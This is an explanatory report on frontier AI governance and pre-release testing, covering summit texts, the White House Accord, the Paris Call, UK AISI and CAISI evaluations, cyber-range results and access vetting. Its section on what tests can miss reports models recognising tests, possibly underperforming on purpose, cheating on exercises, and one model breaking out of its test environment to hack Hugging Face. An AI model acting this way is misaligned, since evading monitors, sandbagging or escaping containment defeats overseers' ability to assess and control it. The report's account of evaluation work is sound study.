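The next two summits added little to these promises. In Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, about sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its first priority was making AI accessible to reduce digital divides. It included "safe" in a list of adjectives, and noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits without extending them. The United States and the United Kingdom, which between them had started the series and were home to most of the leading developers,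 did not sign. A British spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation.

More than eighty governments and international organisations endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. They included China, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. Agreement among so many governments required loose wording. The declaration dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation, for example on shared tools and access to basic AI resources.

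A group of American and Indian developers made two promises in New Delhi. They would publish anonymised statistics about how people use their models, so that governments could better understand the effects on jobs and skills, and they would improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. The second promise has some bearing on safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that its developers tested less. A developer that tests only in English can therefore overestimate its safeguards. Neither promise covered withholding a model or telling governments about its capabilities before release.

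At Évian in June 2026, executives had a working lunch with the G7 leaders, who discussed access to American models. A later section covers the debate over who should have that access and how test results decide it. In November, the Paris signatories listed the earlier work their text built on, citing Seoul for its "Frontier Safety Commitments" but Évian only as "the G7 Evian AI meeting".

One agreement from that summer is missing from the table because its terms are not public. On 4 August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end the confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. Their reaction is understandable, because a small developer that doesn't know the rules cannot easily tell whether its next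 model will fall under them, while the large companies at the meeting could ask.

### The White House Accord

At the next White House meeting, on 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page public document entitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows.

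The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists Elon Musk as signing for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed Biden's commitments in 2023, are not on the list. The meeting followed suggestions from some technology executives that the industry should slow down or risk losing control of its models.

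The Accord consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits", each of which partly checks the one before:

1. The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and after release. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
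2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

Banks and listed companies have long used a similar arrangement for their accounts, and it has the same weakness when nobody outside the company sets the standard. Suppose a developer has a filter meant to block 90% of requests for working attack code. The auditor can examine the logs, try some requests and confirm that the filter blocks 90% as intended. But the third layer does not require the auditor to judge whether 90% is enough for a model of that ability. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes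 that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Each company chooses its own auditor and method.

The fourth layer will also work differently in different firms. At a company whose shares are widely held, independent directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch too early. At Meta, a committee can object, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace its members.

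The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could eventually supply the missing yardstick. The meetings also carry the competition-law risk described earlier. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The firm also points to a gap in the reach of the Accord, which covers companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Few companies train such models but many deploy them, and only six companies have signed so far.

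Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its signatories accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it with broad approval as a path towards self-regulation. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, so it might still pursue a company that breaks a public promise. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

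The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies again. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which carries a White House statement, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will put the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

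This is real progress on a two-month-old text. The order of the steps is a little odd, however, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards that the auditors will apply. The White House's summary also describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which is broader than the Accord's wording about whether controls operate as intended. An auditor hired on the broader terms could tell a board that a model was too dangerous to release even though every control was working. Which terms apply will depend on contracts that the companies don't have to publish.

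### The Paris Call beside the Accord

The Paris Call, signed six weeks after the Accord, is longer and less neatly organized. Its three parts cover evaluating models, responsibility, and sharing information about incidents. Governments and companies make some promises jointly and others separately.

The Dutch and Canadian copies list different numbers of signatories, as noted earlier, so any count needs a date. The Dutch copy, published on Government.nl on 10 November, lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Only Anthropic and OpenAI are on both the Dutch list and the Accord. Several of the other companies are less obvious sources of a model that could help build a weapon, because Synthesia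 makes video presenters and Black Forest Labs is known for image generators.

| Subject | White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack or enter systems unintentionally | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; growing autonomy, misalignment and loss of control |
| Outside examination | An auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls | Independent evaluators examine models, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
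| Source of standards | Regular meetings of the companies | National authorities, plus a common framework still to be written |
| Publication | No promise in the four layers | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a shared public repository |
| Stopping a model | No promise beyond fixing problems | Means to shut down models within the developer's control, including in training and internal use |
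| Incidents | Reports to the company's own board | Alert systems between companies and governments |
| Removal of safeguards | Not mentioned | Developers "acknowledge" the risk |
| Staff who raise concerns | Not mentioned | Governments promise confidential channels; developers recognise the importance of protected reporting lines |
| Who may receive a model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Paris Call covers more than the Accord on paper, but its wording is firmer on some points than on others. Developers "commit" to disclose the abilities, limits and known risks of their models and to put shutdown mechanisms in place. They only "acknowledge" that people can strip safeguards out of a model, and "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and rigorous internal testing. Those last measures are close to the Accord's first two layers, which the companies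 in Washington undertook to carry out. Each text is therefore firmer than the other on some matters. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, so they have promised more, at least in principle, than companies that signed only one.

The Accord requires an outside audit, but the auditor examines the company's controls rather than its models. Under the Paris commitment, an outside evaluator examines the model itself, which is what a government worried about biological weapons would want. But the developers attached two escape clauses. They support such evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside evaluation today could argue that the second clause lets it keep refusing.

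Another paragraph of the Call is much stricter. It commits all signatories, without the qualifier "where appropriate", to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. But it can be hard to find an authority to set those standards. The United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't sign, and Executive Order 14409 rules out any compulsory licence for their models. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, the commitment mostly repeats duties that companies already have under EU law. In Sierra Leone or Bahrain, it may have no effect until the government adopts its own standards or recognises someone else's.

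The clause on publication could be among the more useful parts. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a public repository that might hold test protocols, measuring tools, risk assessments and results. At present, a hospital choosing between two models has to rely on each developer's account of its own tests. But nobody has defined "non-sensitive", and the findings that matter most for security are also the easiest for a developer to call sensitive. Sometimes the developer is right to do so, because a detailed account of how a model failed can show others how to make it fail again.

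The signatories call rapid alert systems for incidents "essential". They want governments and companies to share timely information with each other and among themselves, including warning signs of serious harm as well as incidents that have already happened. But they commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and what its scope could be. The Accord does not mention reporting outside the company. If one of the six companies finds in training that its model has broken into a stranger's network, the fourth layer requires that its board be told, and other laws or agreements determine whether the information goes any further.

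The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it does not apply to downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The clause on removing safeguards is relevant to those copies, but no developer promised anything in it. Mistral and Black Forest Labs release open-weight models, and Hugging Face runs the largest site for downloading them, which probably helps explain the wording. The signatories could have gone further without banning anything. For example, each developer could have agreed to test a model with its refusals removed before publishing the weights, and to report the results.

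The Call also lists a Norwegian-Finnish initiative, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", among the earlier efforts it builds on. Norway and Finland both signed in Paris.

### Who may receive a model

Neither the Accord nor the Paris Call restricts who may receive a frontier model. The "access" in the Accord's first layer is a model's access to other people's computer systems, not people's access to the model. The companies could carry out all four layers and still sell their most capable models to anyone, or publish the weights. The closest the Paris Call comes to such a restriction is the promise to comply with national standards, which would limit who receives a model only if a national authority wrote that limit into them.

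The texts have become less specific about restricting access to model weights. In 2023 the White House signatories promised to keep unreleased weights away from staff who did not need them. In 2024 the Seoul signatories promised to secure such weights and, as a last resort, to withhold any model whose risks they could not control. The Accord's layers do not mention weights, and the Paris Call mentions them only in defence of open-weight development. Neither repeats the promise to withhold such models, although the Paris signatories say they are building on the Seoul commitments. A company that signed at Seoul has not withdrawn from those commitments by signing another text.

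One explanation is that companies now guard their weights for commercial reasons and see no need to promise it again. Another is that the subject has become too contentious for a joint text. France and Mistral would be unlikely to sign a restriction on open weights, and governments that fear losing access to American models would be unlikely to sign a restriction on access. Both explanations are guesses, but either fits what governments did outside the summits in 2026. The United States gave an order when it wanted to decide who could use a particular model, as in its June directive on Anthropic. The companies' own vetting schemes also came from decisions about individual products, and no summit text has yet settled who can use a particular model.

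### Dumfries House and the G20

The Dumfries House Principles are even further from limiting access. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives and others to Dumfries House, his charity's headquarters in Scotland, to ask whether they could jointly support a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, ran confidential discussions afterwards, and the King launched the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), their themes include "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability, but they do not prescribe a system of regulation.

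The most concrete line in the principles, as reported by The National, is about liability: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." If a bank's AI agent lost customers' money, for example, neither the bank nor the developer could put all the blame on the other. But the line gives no method for dividing that responsibility, and courts would not have to follow it.

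It is also unclear who has agreed to the principles. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that leading firms, including Nvidia, agreed to them. The National reports that executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch, but attending does not mean they signed. It describes Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, as the most notable technology figure behind the plan. Principles that nobody has formally signed can still influence what companies consider respectable, but they give outsiders very little basis for holding a particular company to account.

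Governments could next reach an agreement at the G20, a group of large economies whose members produce about 85% of the world's output. Its technology ministers have already approved a consensus statement on AI, research, intellectual property, workforce training and supply chains at a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina (*G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology*, 2026). The United States, which held the presidency, would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, according to a White House official quoted in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026).

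The leaders are due to meet at Trump's golf resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the administration wants a narrower agenda focused on its economic priorities and did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who normally attend. A new agreement on frontier models seems unlikely in this setting.

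Britain takes over the presidency afterwards, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to seek what he calls a "pact" on common AI standards. According to a Politico analysis reported in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, he is expected to begin private talks rather than make any substantial move in Miami, aiming for a wider agreement at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what form the pact would take. Officials speak of something like a coalition of the willing, led by middle powers, but Burnham would still need the United States, China and the companies to accept it.

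## How do governments test a model before release?

Burnham's pact on common standards would need an agreed way of finding out what a model can do. In most of the texts signed since 2023, the signatories promise testing but don't describe it. The methods in use come mainly from two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, and from the companies that give them access to models. A company agrees to provide a model, and the testers give the model tasks and report their findings to the company.

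OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, and UK AISI published the result of its test on 1 December with a long list of caveats, which makes the test a useful example of these steps.

### The agreement and the access

UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on arrangements with each developer. CAISI works under memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding.

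A memorandum can provide for several kinds of access. With ordinary access, testers use the model as a customer would and can measure how well its safeguards work, for example by timing how long a specialist needs to find a jailbreak. They learn less about the model's abilities, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have done the task. To measure abilities, they need a version without safeguards. UK AISI tested such a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). American developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

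Governments learn more from testing both the version without safeguards and the public version. For example, the flaw-finding model might break into eight of ten practice networks without safeguards, while a specialist might need 40 hours to find a jailbreak in the public version (both figures are invented). A government would then know that the model is dangerous and that its safeguards will stop casual misuse but probably not a determined team. The safeguards no longer help if someone steals the weights, because the thief can remove them.

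Testers may also see internal documents, such as the developer's own test results or a description of the training data, which can save time by showing them where to look. But companies have reasons to hesitate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that companies joining the newest American scheme may face more probing questions about how they built their models. It adds that government systems full of model details could attract attackers.

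Governments may test a slightly different version of a model from the one customers get. OpenAI says that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the released version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*.

### The tasks in cyber, biology and loss of control

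UK AISI began testing hacking ability in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It then moved to "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to work its way through.

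The range for GPT-6.2 Astra, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. The designers gave the model a connection to the network, no passwords and the single objective of gaining administrative control of the research systems.

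UK AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took five hours and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

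The testers were also struck that the model formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired its own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Testers assess a model's biological and chemical abilities indirectly, because a direct test of whether it can help make a weapon would involve making one. They can ask it questions that normally require years of laboratory experience to answer, and have specialists grade its answers. They can also check whether it helps people carry out harmless procedures that require similar skills.

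The most informative biological test compares volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only the internet, but it is slow and needs many people. In a hypothetical trial where 5 of 20 volunteers succeed with the model and 3 of 20 succeed without it, the difference could easily be luck. A trial large enough to give a clear answer may take longer than the developer is willing to wait. Some questions in these fields are classified, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified environments.

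Tests for loss of control examine whether a model could escape its developer's supervision and whether it would try. Testers can measure its ability by seeing whether it can copy itself to another computer inside a sealed environment. To find out whether it would try, they might give it routine work on a company's servers, leave it an opportunity to switch off the monitoring, and watch what it does. This second test requires the version that the developer intends to release. A version with its safeguards trained away is good for measuring abilities, but it may be more likely to misbehave than the product.

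CAISI, the NIST center renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump's order on terminology, puts less emphasis on this last field. It says it will concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

### What testers can do with a bad result

The developer receives the test results first and can then retrain the model, add filters, delay the release or decide that the result is acceptable. MeriTalk reported that when the American institute signed its first agreements in 2024, it and its British counterpart planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements.

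Testers also inform their own governments. Burnham had UK AISI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before he made a statement on AI on 30 November. The findings became public the next day. In Washington, officials take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce also covers nuclear security and conventional military abilities.

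A government can use a bad result to warn possible victims. Alongside UK AISI's report, the NCSC advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. That advice is useful whatever the developer decides, but it came about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. An attacker who got round the safeguards on the first day would have had those two weeks to use the model before organisations received the advice.

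Neither body can order a company to hold a model back, though other parts of government sometimes can. The testers still have some influence, because they may say publicly that a company released a model against their advice. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements in the United States made no provision for publishing results, so testers have less influence there.

### How the British and American arrangements differ

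UK AISI has published more about its methods than its American counterpart, but it depends on foreign companies for access to most frontier models. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that UK AISI would not get to test either company's new models. OpenAI evidently did not withhold everything, since UK AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The institute also plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models, but needs their agreement.

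The United States has more domestic developers and has brought more of them into its scheme. Under agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, the institute was to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and CAISI said it had renegotiated its existing partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, but the announcement didn't include the results.

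CAISI also assesses models from companies that have no such agreement with it. One was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on 16 June 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone, including CAISI, could download and test it without permission.

A month after the May agreements, Executive Order 14409 set up a second American route. Trump had planned to sign a broader order in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role.

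Under the order, officials use classified benchmarks to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides which models are above it and designates them as covered frontier models. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI might still examine it under its own agreements.

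Developers who volunteer can ask officials whether a model still in development meets the threshold, and can work with them to choose "trusted partners" that will get a covered model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before those partners receive the model. If the developer of the flaw-finding model planned to give it to banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 May, the government could start work on 30 January. The developer could also offer the government a single day, since the order sets no minimum.

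Because the order rules out compulsory licensing, no developer has to take part. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

Officials had until 1 August to write the detailed framework, and an official announced on 3 August that it was ready (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Officials discussed it with the companies at the White House on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) describes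 an expectation of access "at least 30 days" before public release. The order instead says "up to 30 days" before release to partners, and outsiders cannot tell which rule the framework contains.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". Classifying the benchmark tasks makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score below the threshold. The reason for keeping the length of the review or the list of participants secret is less clear. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had publicly asked for "defined criteria, timelines" and a process that lets companies deploy models quickly.

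The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) set out what remained unclear in *The Many Open Questions*. He calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's wording. He also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose access to American models even if their developers were willing to share them.

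CAISI also has a role in the framework, and the US government may soon merge the two routes. The administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason.

| | UK AISI | CAISI's agreements | Order 14409 framework |
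|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2023 | August 2024, extended in May 2026 | Order in June 2026, framework in August |
| Lead | Science department | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Companies | By arrangement with each | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Those that volunteer; no public list |
| Main dangers | Cyber, biology, chemistry, loss of control | Cyber, biology, chemistry | Cyber |
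| Early access | Before release, with no fixed period | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Results | Some published in detail | Few published | Classified, shared with developers "as appropriate" |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

### Reading the published numbers

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026, shows how much a test can establish. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.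 The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could be as low as about 7% or as high as 65%, assuming that each attempt is independent of the others. A model with a 7% success rate would get three or more successes in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts, and a model with a 65% success rate would get three or fewer about as often. Statisticians usually treat any rate between these limits as compatible with the result and call the range a 95% confidence interval.

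Zero successes in ten attempts would have been less reassuring than it sounds. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. With *p* at 31%, that is roughly 2.5%, or one in 40 again. A developer could therefore report that its model failed all ten attempts even though it would succeed nearly a third of the time.

The table shows the same calculation for later results. The May results, from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, include a second range, Cooling Tower, and a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

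| Model | Range | Successes | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

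The apparent doubling of skill between the first two rows is weak evidence of progress, because two equally good models that each succeed about half the time would differ by this much or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. The stronger sign is that the later checkpoint finished Cooling Tower, which the April version could not. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is much less ambiguous. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also solved Zero Energy in every run it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, but that record is harder to interpret because it leaves out any runs that stopped early.

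More attempts would narrow these estimates. To show with the same confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 370 attempts with no successes. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 a run, these would cost about $62,000 and take about 12 days on 20 copies of the test range. Failed runs may last longer and cost more, but the sum is small for a government testing whether a model can break into hospitals. Even low success rates may matter, because an attacker whose model succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts, unless the early failures alert the victim.

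UK AISI also tracks the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean a nearly sixfold increase in a year rather than threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

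### What a test can miss

When a test is so easy that several models score close to 100%, the tester cannot tell which is most dangerous or what harder tasks each could complete. UK AISI keeps scores comparable over time by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, on each task it uses to calculate its trend. Without that limit, models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a trend.

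A model that succeeds on a range may still fail against a real company. Nobody was defending the networks in The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond. The institute had switched off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the network's setup let the models skip a stage meant to be an obstacle. The NCSC's Peter Haigh therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

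Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached its budget of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more might get further. UK AISI did not measure how much GPT-6.2 Astra could help a human hacker, who might correct its mistakes. The institute called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

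Short testing periods make testers more likely to underestimate a model. With five days and one copy of Zero Energy, a tester could fit in only two typical runs by GPT-6 Astra, one after the other, with little time to investigate a strange result or try better tools. The developer may also keep training the model during testing, and the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview shows that test results for an early version can quickly become outdated.

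A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes written during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. This matters less for hacking, since a model that takes over a practice network can do so whatever it believed about the exercise. It matters a great deal for loss of control, because a model that leaves the monitoring alone when it suspects a test may act differently in real use. A model could also deliberately do badly on a dangerous task. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model may notice a test without writing anything about it.

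Models can also score too high by cheating, a problem that CAISI's research blog has discussed. For example, a model might find the answer to an exercise online instead of working it out. Testers can't detect this from scores alone, so somebody has to read the records of what the model did. For one typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, those records come to 73 million tokens.

Cutting a model off from the internet prevents that kind of cheating, as long as the model can't break out. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Government testers who work on models with the safeguards removed need to prepare for the same danger.

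Even careful testers can get different results from the same model. In the first joint exercise of the international network of institutes, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, according to NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch. Those tests were fairly simple. In a long cyber exercise, testers also choose the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, so two governments could reach different conclusions about whether the same model is dangerous.

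A government cannot test a model before release with tools that do not exist yet. Developers and users connect a model to software that lets it search, run programs, keep notes or divide work among several copies of itself. UK AISI uses a simple version of such software for its trend measurements and says that better versions would raise the scores. If someone builds a better version after release, the model may gain an ability it lacked when the government tested it. The developer of a hosted model can then add safeguards or withdraw the model, which is one reason CAISI's agreements provide for testing after release as well as before. An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once it is in circulation, so later tests can only show people what it can do.

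## How does a test result decide who gets a model?

The developer decides who may use a model, sometimes because a government has asked or ordered it to restrict access. No formula ties that decision to the model's score on a cyber range. Anthropic and OpenAI made several such decisions between April and September 2026. Both gave the riskiest functions to selected defenders first, but the model with the most alarming test results was not always the most tightly restricted.

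### Who gets in first

Claude Mythos Preview is a real model like the flaw-finding one in the earlier examples. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would keep the model off general sale and give it to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system known for its security.

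Anthropic looked for partners whose software many other people run. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic applied the same reasoning on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

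The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. Attackers could also reach the model through a partner. For example, a criminal who steals a water company engineer's login could use the model through that engineer's account.

### What the public gets instead

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. The most important safeguards are classifiers, AI filters that screen for cyberattacks, most questions about biology and chemistry, and the bulk questioning that distillation requires. When a classifier detects one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

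A classifier can't reliably identify who is making a request. A request to find flaws in payment software may look the same whether it comes from the bank's security team or a thief, so Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. As an invented example, suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and the classifiers interrupt 99% of those and 4% of the harmless ones. They would stop 99 malicious sessions and about 40,000 harmless ones. Loosening the classifiers would interrupt fewer harmless sessions but let more attackers through.

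Vetting avoids this problem by checking the user as well as the request. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for looser safeguards through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three levels of access since 6 October. Applicants need a paid account. Glasswing members are moving to the level called Specialized Access. Anthropic also planned a scheme for biologists, who would get a model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still in place, because a vaccine researcher doesn't need attack code.

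The checks continue after a user gets access. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who would normally expect more privacy. Requests that look innocent individually may add up to an attack when they come from the same account, and the company can't see the pattern if it has deleted the earlier ones.

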